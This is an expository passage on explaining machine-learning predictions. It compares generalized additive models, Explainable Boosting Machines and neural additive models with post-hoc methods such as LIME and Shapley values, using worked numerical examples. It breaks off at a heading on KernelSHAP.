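# Generalized additive models, neural networks and what counts as explaining a prediction

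## Two ways to explain a model's prediction

A generalized additive model predicts by adding up one contribution for each fact it receives about a case. Each contribution comes from a curve, so a person can draw the whole model on a page or two. A neural network mixes the same facts together through layers of arithmetic, so nobody can draw it this way. People usually explain its predictions afterwards, one at a time, with methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which give each fact a score for its part in one prediction. People call both the curves and the scores explanations, but they answer different questions, and researchers disagree about how well either does so.

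### Tables, training and log-odds

Additive models mostly work on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each recorded property. The properties that a model takes as inputs are its features. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986), the paper that introduced the method, analysed a small table of this kind. Its 306 rows were patients from a study at a Chicago hospital, all of whom had undergone surgery for breast cancer. The three features were the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes under the arm that tested positive. The outcome, in another column, was whether the patient survived at least five years.

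Training turns such a table into a model. An algorithm goes through rows with known outcomes and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those outcomes well. The trained model can then predict a new patient's outcome from their features.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction is usually a probability, but many models compute it from the log-odds. If p is the probability, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). An even chance has log-odds of 0. Log-odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−s)), so a patient whose contributions sum to 1 has a predicted chance of survival of about 73%. Hastie and Tibshirani preferred this scale because a sum of curves can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The scale makes contributions slightly harder to interpret, because they add up in log-odds and a contribution of 0.4 from age does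 not correspond to any fixed number of percentage points.

### Why visible weights are not enough

The weights of a neural network are its adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The next layer of units takes those outputs as its inputs. Each of these steps is easy, but a weight has no fixed meaning on its own.

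A unit in a neural network might take inputs a and b and output 2a − 3b when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. If b is 0, raising a from 1 to 2 raises the output from 2 to 4. If b is 2, the same change leaves the output at 0. So how a affects the output depends on b as well as on the weight of 2. In a full network, this unit's output feeds into other units with the same property. Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Nobody can follow them all from input to output and get an idea of what the network will do for the next patient.

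A black-box model is one whose input-output behaviour people cannot read from its structure. A neural network would remain one even if a company published every weight. People also commonly use the term for functions that a company keeps secret, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies it both to these and to functions too complicated for a human to comprehend. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but not the complexity, which separates neural networks from additive models.

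A glass-box model is one whose builders offer its structure as the explanation for its predictions, but a structure can be visible and still not explain much.

### Scope and origin

A single-prediction explanation accounts for the model's output for one input, such as a prediction of 73% for a particular patient. A model-level explanation accounts for how the model behaves on all inputs, such as how its predictions depend on age in general. Much of the literature calls these "local" and "global" explanations.

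A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that is applied after training and often doesn't use the model's internals. A glass-box model needs no such method, because the model, or part of it, is the explanation.

Every combination of scope and origin exists, though people tend to confuse the two because the best-known post-hoc methods explain single predictions, while the builders of glass-box models like to show the whole model. LIME is post-hoc and explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs near one case. A partial dependence plot is post-hoc and model-level. To make one for age, an analyst sets age to 40 in every row of the table, averages the model's predictions, does the same for 41, 42 and so on, and plots the averages. The resulting curve looks much like a curve from an additive model, but it is only an average, and the black box may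 treat individual patients very differently. A small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, is a glass box. Printing the tree gives a model-level explanation, and the path one patient takes down it explains a single prediction. Neither requires a separate method.

Not everyone counts that last combination as separate. The survey behind the University of York's *Interpretability techniques* classifies every model that is transparent by its own structure as globally transparent, on the grounds that a model cannot be simple enough to understand for some decisions and not for others. Molnar's *Methods Overview* gives what looks like a good counterexample, an image classifier that finds the most similar stored images and returns their most common label. Those images completely explain the prediction, even to someone who doesn't know how the classifier behaves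 elsewhere. Similarly, no one can take in a very large decision tree as a whole, but the path for one patient may be only ten questions long.

The line between glass-box and post-hoc explanation is blurry. Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, usually counts as a glass box. It has one weight per feature, on the log-odds scale. An analyst who wants the effects in probabilities has to do a further calculation after training, and Molnar points out that the same calculation works on any other model.

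### Three senses of transparency

Calling a model a glass box also doesn't specify what people should be able to see in it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers simply declared their models interpretable, and questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In the magazine version, Lipton distinguishes three meanings of "transparent".

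- **Simulatability**: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability**: each part of the model, including each input, has a meaning that a person can state.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

A linear model with three plain features is simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. With several thousand more features, it is no longer simulatable, and Lipton remarks that a compact neural network could then be more transparent. A linear model is no longer decomposable when its inputs are heavily processed, because a weight is unintelligible if the quantity it applies to is. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likewise requires that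 a model's features be interpretable or that someone map them back to features that are. Lipton regards the advantage of linear models as uncontroversial only for algorithmic transparency.

Even a short linear model with plain features can mislead. Suppose such a model predicts flu risk and includes vaccination as a feature. Lipton observes that the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. This is probably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, so without those features vaccination partly stands in for vulnerability. Either way, the weight has a clear meaning within the model, but most readers would interpret it differently.

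Additive models are interpretable mainly because they are decomposable. Lipton links decomposability to what Lou and colleagues, who helped bring additive models into machine learning, call intelligibility. Each feature has its own curve, which a person can interpret if the feature itself is meaningful. A person may still be unable to work through the whole model in their head, and the vaccination problem applies to additive models too, because a linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight.

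Lipton's complaint still applies. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, found no consistent definition of inherent explainability and no agreed test for it, only metrics and appeals to intuition. They propose a test and distinguish a model that can be explained from one for which someone has produced and verified an explanation. That distinction seems useful for additive models, whose plots are so easy to make that it is tempting to treat making them as the whole job of explaining the model.

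### Faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, but it need not make the model transparent in any of Lipton's senses. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on images in which the only orange objects are basketballs, so it labels everything orange a basketball. If it labeled a pumpkin a basketball, "because the pumpkin is orange" would be a faithful explanation.

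Explanations of glass-box models are faithful almost automatically, because the structure shown to the user is the one that computes the prediction. Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations because they lack this guarantee. A simple model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and a user facing one decision can't tell which group it falls in. Even a model that closely matches the black box's predictions can be an unfaithful explanation, because it may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, with race among the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear.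 A linear model could therefore put weight on race and match the scores closely even if COMPAS never used race as an input.

Rudin goes further, arguing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model redundant. This argument is persuasive for explanations that try to replace the whole model, but less so for narrower ones. An analyst can lower the age in a patient's data by ten years, run the network again and report the new output, and that report is exactly true of the network. Molnar accordingly treats such what-if methods as faithful to the raw predictions, but describes LIME and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to predictions, as a kind of model on top of the model.

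Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for replacing the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness with degrees, since no explanation of a large network may be able to meet the strict standard. Degrees are fine for comparing methods, but a method that is faithful in nine cases out of ten can still give a defendant an unfaithful explanation of the prediction used at their bail hearing.

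### From curves to scores

Statisticians were fitting linear models early in the 19th century, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020). *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) traces the additive model to a 1981 paper by Friedman and Stuetzle, and describes it as more flexible than a linear model and more interpretable than an unrestricted surface. Hastie and Tibshirani extended it to yes-or-no outcomes and survival times in a 1986 paper.

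Hastie and Tibshirani give a problem of estimation, not readability, as their main motive for generalized additive models. One can predict a patient's outcome by averaging over similar patients, but with many features, hardly any patients are similar in all of them. Fitting one curve at a time only requires patients who are similar in one feature. Hastie and Tibshirani present the "easier interpretations" of each variable as a further benefit, and in the same paper they worry that dependence between features could make the individual curves hard to interpret.

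Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", as Bau (2024) quotes in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*. This became a practical problem in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures, by a wide margin. Researchers then had a strong reason to use models that nobody had designed to be readable. Work on explaining these models took off around 2015, judging by the search and citation counts that Molnar and colleagues collected, and much of it went into methods that vary a model's inputs without examining its internals. Most of the literature is still about post-hoc methods, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), because black boxes often predict better than the alternatives.

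Neural networks took the lead later on tables than on images. Everyday work on tables still relies mainly on tree ensembles, according to *TabFM* (2026). These combine many decision trees into one prediction and are usually black boxes too. On standard benchmarks of small to medium size, however, neural networks have now overtaken them. *TabPFN-3* (2026) credits this change, which took about a year, to tabular foundation models. Such a network takes in the labelled rows of a new table together with the cases to predict, and makes its predictions in one pass, without separate training for that table. It uses the same weights for every table, so a doctor who inspects them learns even less about how the network will use the ages of these particular patients.

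A doctor with the breast cancer table could ask for either kind of explanation. An additive model would come with three curves that apply to every patient, while a neural network with a post-hoc method would come with three scores that apply to one patient. Does a curve for each feature explain what the model predicts? Does a list of feature scores for one case explain the prediction for that case?

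## How an additive model computes a prediction

A generalized additive model with n features has the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the features, y is the outcome, and E[y] is the expected value of the outcome for a case with those features. If y is 1 for patients who die and 0 for patients who survive, E[y] is the probability of death. The intercept, b0, is the same for every patient. Each f is a shape function, a curve that converts the value of one feature into a contribution to the sum. The link function, g, relates the sum to the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually the log-odds, so the model computes the sum and then converts it into a probability.

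Different kinds of outcome need different links. A model of house prices can use the sum itself as its prediction. Models of how many claims a driver will make often use the logarithm. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) write in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* that this link gives the multiplicative structure actuaries traditionally use. A contribution of 0.2 from the driver's age then multiplies the expected number of claims by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

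Curves, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression, can represent a risk of death that is lowest at normal blood pressure and rises when pressure is higher or lower.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts death from age, blood pressure and asthma, with an intercept of −3.0. For one elderly patient with asthma and dangerously low blood pressure, the contributions are +1.2 for age, +0.9 for blood pressure and −0.4 for asthma. The log-odds of death are

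−3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3

and the probability is 1/(1+e^1.3), or about 21%. That is the entire calculation. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe each curve as a lookup table, and anyone with the three plots could make this prediction with a pocket calculator. The contributions also serve as a single-prediction explanation. Age raised this patient's log-odds most, then blood pressure, and asthma lowered them.

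In this hospital, 20% of patients have asthma. The asthma term adds −0.4 to the log-odds for patients who have asthma and +0.1 for those who don't. Models trained on real pneumonia patients have also learned a negative sign for asthma, although it looks medically wrong. If the same patient's record showed no asthma, the log-odds would be −0.8 and the probability about 31%.

The difference in log-odds is −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5. It is the same for every patient because the intercept and the contributions from age and blood pressure appear in both sums and cancel. The difference in probability varies, as two more invented patients show.

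| Patient | Age and blood pressure together | Log-odds with / without asthma | Probability with / without asthma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, normal blood pressure | −1.1 | −4.5 / −4.0 | 1.1% / 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| The patient above | +2.1 | −1.3 / −0.8 | 21.4% / 31.0% | 9.6 points |
| Very old, very low blood pressure | +3.4 | 0.0 / +0.5 | 50.0% / 62.2% | 12.2 points |

Asthma multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for every patient in this model. The change in probability varies, so "asthma lowers the risk by ten percentage points" would be badly wrong for some patients, even if it were true of one. Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. This model has no interactions in log-odds, but in probabilities the effect of asthma depends on age. When researchers say that an additive model has no interactions, they mean on the scale on which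 the model adds its terms.

### Why each curve averages zero

The formula doesn't determine the height of each curve. If an analyst adds 5 to the age curve at every age and subtracts 5 from the intercept, every prediction stays the same, but the new plot makes age appear to raise everyone's risk. Hastie and Tibshirani therefore required each curve to average zero, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard convention. The average is taken over the patients in the training data, so common values count more than rare ones. The asthma contributions average zero, since 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.

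A centred contribution compares a patient with the average rather than with someone who lacks the condition, so asthma scores −0.4 in the worked example even though removing it changes the log-odds by 0.5. The contribution also depends on how common the condition is in the data. If half of the patients had asthma, centring the same model would change the contribution of having asthma from −0.4 to −0.25. The contribution of not having it would be +0.25 and the intercept would be −3.15, but every patient's prediction would stay the same.

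The intercept is the average log-odds, and people can easily mistake it for the average risk. An intercept of −3.0 corresponds to a probability of 4.7%, which is the prediction for a patient whose contributions add up to zero. The average predicted risk is likely to be higher, because at low probabilities a rise in log-odds increases the probability more than an equal fall reduces it. Raising the log-odds from −3.0 to −2.0 gives 11.9%, while lowering them to −4.0 gives 1.8%. A real model in Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, which predicts who will buy caravan insurance, shows a gap of this kind. Its intercept of −3.364 corresponds to 3.3%, but about 6% of the customers in the test data had bought a policy.

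Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Additive Models* that centring also lets an analyst delete a curve, such as the one for race in a model of reoffending, without biasing the predictions. Deleting the curve leaves the average of the sum exactly unchanged and the average probability roughly unchanged.

Centring fixes only the height of each curve. When features are correlated, part of one curve's shape can be moved to another with little change in the predictions, which is one reason why equally accurate additive models can have different curves.

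### Backfitting

The traditional way to find the curves is backfitting. It relies on a smoother, which is any procedure that fits a curve to a scatter of points. In their 1986 paper, Hastie and Tibshirani mostly used one that fits a straight line to the points nearest each value and takes the line's height at that value as the height of the curve. Using more points for each line makes the curve smoother.

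Later work often uses splines, which are weighted sums of simple fixed curves. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) describes choosing the weights by minimising the prediction error plus a "wiggliness" penalty of λ∫f″(x)²dx for each curve f. The second derivative f″ is large where a curve bends sharply, so a large λ forces the curve towards a straight line and a small λ lets it follow the data closely. Software can find the weights for all the splines in one calculation, but backfitting works with any smoother.

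Backfitting starts with every curve at zero and fits the first curve to the outcome. It fits the second curve to the residuals, the part of the outcome that the first curve doesn't explain, and the third to what the first two leave unexplained. Once every feature has a curve, the algorithm refits the first one to what all the others leave unexplained. It then refits each of the other curves in the same way, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing.

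A small example shows why one pass isn't enough. Each of ten patients stays in hospital for 2 days, plus 4 if they are old and 2 if they have high blood pressure. Four are old with high blood pressure, four are young with normal blood pressure, one is old with normal blood pressure, and one is young with high blood pressure. The old patients stay 5.2 days longer than the young ones on average, so the first pass estimates the effect of age as 5.2 days. This is too high because most of the old patients also have high blood pressure. After subtracting this age effect, the algorithm estimates the effect of blood pressure as only 1.3 days. On the second pass, it refits age after subtracting the blood pressure effect, and the estimates become 4.4 and 1.7 days. On the third pass they are 4.2 and 1.9, and they continue towards the correct values of 4 and 2.

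Yes-or-no outcomes need an extra step, because the log-odds of a recorded 0 or 1 are infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani's local scoring algorithm replaces each outcome with a finite target, the patient's current sum plus (y − p)/(p(1−p)), where y is the outcome and p is the current predicted probability. For the patient with a sum of −1.3, the target is about 3.4 if they died and −2.6 if they survived. The algorithm backfits the curves to these targets, weighting each patient by p(1−p), then recomputes the probabilities and targets and repeats.

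### Explainable Boosting Machines

Splines represent sudden jumps poorly, so Lou and colleagues tried building the curves from decision trees, which capture jumps well. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) grew out of this work. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft released the first implementation in the software package InterpretML.

The algorithm first divides each numerical feature into bins, such as narrow ranges of age, and gives each category of a non-numerical feature its own bin. By default, InterpretML allows up to 1,024 bins per feature. The intercept starts at the constant that best fits the outcomes, and all the curves start at zero.

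Next, the algorithm computes a residual for each patient, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the outcome minus the predicted probability. It fits a very small tree to the residuals, using only age. With the default of two leaves, the tree splits the patients once and might output −0.5 for those under 67 and +0.9 for everyone else. The algorithm multiplies these outputs by a learning rate of 0.04 and adds them to the age curve, which now has a small step at 67. It then recomputes the residuals and fits a tree that uses only blood pressure, then one that uses only asthma, and returns to age. Training can last for 25,000 rounds, but it ends sooner if predictions stop improving on the 15% of the data set aside for checking.

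The learning rate is low so that the order of the features doesn't matter. Each step is too small for one feature to account for much of the effect before the model fits the others. In the hospital-stay example, blood pressure received a difference of 1.3 days on the first pass because it went second, and it would have received 4.4 if it had gone first. With a learning rate of 0.04, it would receive 0.171 days if it went second and 0.176 if it went first.

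After training, the algorithm adds together all the trees that used age. Each tree is a step function of age, so their sum is also a step function and can be stored as a table with one number for each age bin. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an accurate curve takes millions of trees, but nobody needs to look at them once the table exists.

An EBM usually repeats the whole procedure on resampled versions of the data, 16 by default in InterpretML, and averages the curves. It can also average several trees within each step. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) credits both kinds of averaging with making the curves smoother and easier to interpret. The spread between the repeated curves also gives error bars, which indicate how much a curve might change with new data. Fang and colleagues object that these error bars are slow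 to compute and have only a heuristic justification. They propose keeping a running average of the trees instead of a running sum, and prove that this gives valid confidence intervals for each curve under certain assumptions about the data and the trees.

### Adding pairs of features

A GA2M adds functions of two features to the sum:

g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Two features can appear together in a formula without interacting. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x1²x3) + x2x3. The first term equals 2log(x1) + log(x3), so separate curves for x1 and x3 can represent it exactly. Only x2 and x3 need a joint function, for the second term.

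Choosing which pairs to include is difficult because there are so many. Greenwell's insurance model has 85 features, which form 3,570 pairs, and fitting a good function for each would take far too long. Lou and colleagues' selection method, FAST, tests each pair with a very crude function instead. It first fits all the single-feature curves and computes the residuals. For each pair, it then makes one cut on each feature, which divides the data into four groups, and uses the average residual in each group as the prediction. It tries every combination of cuts and ranks the pairs by how much the best one reduces the error. If low blood pressure is more dangerous for old patients than the sum of the two curves predicts, old patients with low blood pressure will have positive residuals on average, and the pair will rank highly. If the two features don't interact, all four averages should be close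 to zero.

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 rows generated from an invented formula with ten features and eleven truly interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of those pairs at the top but put the eleventh below a false pair. The ranking took about ten seconds, while a slightly more accurate method took almost a week. FAST was much less reliable with many features, and with 100 it needed a million or more rows to rank the pairs reasonably well.

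Correlated features can also cause FAST to select the wrong pairs. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature closely correlated with a relevant one, FAST could select a pair containing the irrelevant feature. That pair's weight shrank quickly once the algorithm fitted the chosen pairs together, which suggests that a mistaken choice often does little harm. Still, a pair's presence in the model is weak evidence that its two features interact.

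After choosing the pairs, the algorithm keeps the single-feature curves fixed and fits the pair functions to the residuals. Greenwell's model has 77 pair functions. They are usually drawn as heat maps, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. To predict, the model looks up one more number per pair. If the patient in the worked example fell in a cell worth +0.2 on a heat map of age and blood pressure, the log-odds would rise to −1.1 and the probability to 25%.

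The age curve alone would then no longer give the effect of age, because that effect would also depend on blood pressure. Asthma, which is not in any pair, would still lower everyone's log-odds by 0.5. Krúpová and colleagues add that the curve for a single feature can change when a pair function is added to the model, because the same predictions can be split between the curve and the pair function in more than one way.

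### Neural additive models

A neural additive model, or NAM, uses neural networks to produce the curves. Agarwal and colleagues gave each feature its own small subnetwork, which takes only that feature's value as input and outputs one number, the feature's contribution. The model adds the contributions to the intercept and converts the sum into a prediction in the usual way. In one of their two designs, each subnetwork has three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units.

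During training, the algorithm makes predictions for a batch of 1,024 cases, measures the error and adjusts the weights of all the subnetworks together, rather than one feature at a time, to reduce it. Penalties discourage large weights and large contributions. The algorithm may also switch off whole subnetworks at random, which tends to spread the contributions across correlated features. After training, it centres each subnetwork's curve by subtracting the average output, and adjusts the intercept to compensate.

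Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary units learn curves that are too smooth. They made a dataset in which the probability of a positive label jumped randomly from each of 100 evenly spaced inputs to the next, and a network with 1,024 ordinary units missed most of the jumps. Their second design therefore uses units that multiply the input by e^w, where w is the weight. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so small changes to the weights during training can produce a very steep step.

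### What a plot of a subnetwork captures

The model is presented as transparent, although it is a collection of neural networks whose weights are as opaque as those of any other network. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan's *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) counts 6,401 weights in each subnetwork of the three-layer design. A doctor who studied all of these weights would not know whether the model assigns a higher risk to a patient of 80 than to a patient of 70.

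The subnetwork for age has only one input, so the doctor can run it for every whole age from 18 to 100 and write down the 83 outputs. For any patient in that range whose age is recorded in whole years, the subnetwork's contribution is one of those numbers, regardless of blood pressure or asthma. In their slides *NAMs*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues describe replacing the subnetworks with graphs in this way after training.

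The same approach fails for an ordinary network because the effect of age can depend on every other feature. With twenty features that each take ten values, a full table of its behaviour would need 10^20 entries, while a NAM would need twenty tables of ten entries each.

A NAM is transparent because people can understand the function it computes, even though the neural networks that compute it are opaque. The same is true of an EBM, since people don't read its trees.

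Agarwal and colleagues call the plots "an *exact* description" of how the model computes a prediction. This is literally true for an EBM, because each curve has a finite number of steps. A NAM's curve for a blood test with many decimal places must be drawn from a sample of points, and a narrow spike could fall between two of them, particularly if the network uses units designed to produce steep steps. This seems a minor problem, because anyone who is worried can run the subnetwork at more points. More importantly, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the plots do not explain why the model learned these curves or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure.

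The features can also share one network, as they do in Radenovic and colleagues' neural basis model. The network takes a single number and, in most of their experiments, produces 100 outputs. Each feature's curve is its own weighted sum of those outputs. None of the network's roughly 63,000 weights is specific to age, but the age curve still depends only on age, so a plot captures it as well as it would if age had its own network.

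How easily a function in the model can be plotted depends on how many features enter it before the final sum. With 100 values per feature, a function of one feature takes 100 numbers to describe, which fit on a curve. A function of two features takes 10,000, which fit on a heat map, though Radenovic and colleagues concede that pairwise functions are harder to visualise. A function of three features takes a million, and no single flat picture can show them all.

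## How LIME and Shapley values explain one prediction

LIME and Shapley-value methods run the model on many altered versions of a case and use its outputs to compute one score per feature. They don't need the model's weights, so they work on any black-box model.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that case. One of their classifiers sorted internet discussion posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. LIME explains its prediction for one post in five steps.

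1. It lists the words in the post and represents the post by a 1 for each word.
2. It produces thousands of altered posts by deleting words at random, which turns some of the 1s into 0s.
3. It runs the classifier on every altered post and records the predicted probability of atheism.
4. It gives each altered post a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original post and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. A post at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a post at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02.
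5. It selects a few words and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words. Posts with large weights count most.

The explanation is the linear model's coefficients, one per selected word. For images, the 1s and 0s stand for patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

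Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, z is an altered post, z′ is its list of 1s and 0s, and π(z) is its weight. The sum covers all the altered posts and is small when g closely matches the classifier on posts similar to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME chooses words with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero. LIME then refits the coefficients of the chosen words.

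The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back from training, but a LIME explanation of one post exposed a serious problem that the accuracy figure had hidden. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on that post, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of this collection of posts that would be useless anywhere else.

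Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two ways LIME can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no single patch of the image is responsible, so switching patches on and off can't explain the label. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear explanation that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well g matches the model on the altered inputs and showing the user the result.

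### The choice of neighbourhood

The width σ can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model has one numerical feature, x, and outputs x³, and an analyst wants to explain its output at x = 0. The analyst fits a straight line to the outputs between −h and h, with every point counting equally. The best slope, a, minimises the average of (x³ − ax)², so

a = (average of x⁴) / (average of x²) = (h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 0.6h²

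The slope is 0.006 with h = 0.1, which makes the feature seem unimportant, and 2.4 with h = 2, which makes it seem very important. The true slope of the curve at 0 is 0.

Both lines are correct, but the first describes the effect of tiny changes in x and the second the effect of large ones. Checking the fit doesn't help choose between them, because the line accounts for 84% of the variation in the outputs whatever h is. So a doctor who sees a LIME score without its neighbourhood doesn't know what size of change it describes. A plot of the curve would show the effects of both tiny and large changes.

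### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Several researchers had already applied them to models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the version called SHAP. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

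The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, it is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the prediction itself. The Shapley value of feature i, in a model with n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i becomes known after the features in S. When the features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of i is the average change that revealing i makes to the expected output, over all orders.

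Only this rule meets four conditions at once:

- **Efficiency**: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Symmetry**: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- **Dummy**: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity**: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

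Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule from a slightly different list of conditions. One condition, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score must not fall.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give this uniqueness less weight in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The uniqueness depends on additivity, which a game theory textbook they cite calls "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, splitting the total equally among all the features that ever make a difference would also satisfy the remaining conditions, though it would explain little. Additivity is attractive for models that are themselves sums, but it is harder to justify for a neural network.

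### Two fair bits

The smallest interesting example is a model that outputs x1 × x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The output is 1 only if both features are 1, so its average is 1/4. The value function is:

| Known features | Expected output for the case (1, 1) | Expected output for the case (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
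| x2 only | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

For the case (1, 1), revealing x1 first raises the expected output by 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/2. Revealing it second raises the expected output by 1/2, from 1/2 to 1. x1's score is the average of these two increases, 3/8, and x2 gets the same score by symmetry. The two scores add up to 3/4, which is the prediction, 1, minus the average output, 1/4.

For the case (1, 0), revealing x1 first again raises the expected output by 1/4. But once x2 is known to be 0, the output must be 0, so revealing x1 makes no difference. The score for x1 is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 1/8. For x2, the two changes are −1/4 and −1/2, so its score is −3/8.

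The first feature is 1 in both cases, but it scores 3/8 in one and 1/8 in the other. Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction equally among the features involved, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, so a feature's score depends on the rest of the case as well as on its own value. If x1 were asthma, the same model could give two patients with asthma different scores for it, and a reader couldn't tell from either score alone that the other feature was responsible.

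### What "unknown" means

When features are correlated, the model's expected output with some features unknown has at least two reasonable definitions. The interventional value function fixes the known features at the patient's values and takes the others from randomly chosen rows of the data, even if those rows belong to very different patients. The observational value function, which some papers call conditional, averages the output only over patients who share the known values.

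Suppose a hospital records smoking in two columns that always agree, and half of its patients smoke. A model outputs 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, but it uses only the first column. A smoker's output is 1/2 above the average, and Shapley values divide that 1/2 between the columns. Under the interventional definition, the first column gets all of it, because the second never changes the output. Under the observational definition, revealing either column raises the expected output to 1. Each column is revealed first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 1/4.

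Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22. An auditor looking for discrimination might prefer the observational scores, because these can show that a model's predictions follow a protected characteristic through some other feature. Some researchers, however, find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model ignores. The two sides disagree about whether the scores should describe the model alone or the model together with its data.

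Both definitions also have technical problems. The interventional one requires running the model on cases that can't exist. If the features include height, weight and body mass index, it combines one patient's height and weight with another patient's body mass index. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it may be close to arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores.

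The observational definition avoids impossible cases but requires an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed for every combination of known ones. Its scores also depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. If an exact copy of x2 is added to the data and the two-bit model never uses it, the scores for (1, 1) change from 3/8 each to 5/12 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and its copy. Together, x2 and its copy score 1/3, less than the 3/8 that x2 had alone, although the model's predictions do not change. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a related failure when one feature is a noisy function of another. It also finds that SHAP may meet three other stability conditions only under restrictive assumptions, such as a smooth model.

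### KernelSHAP

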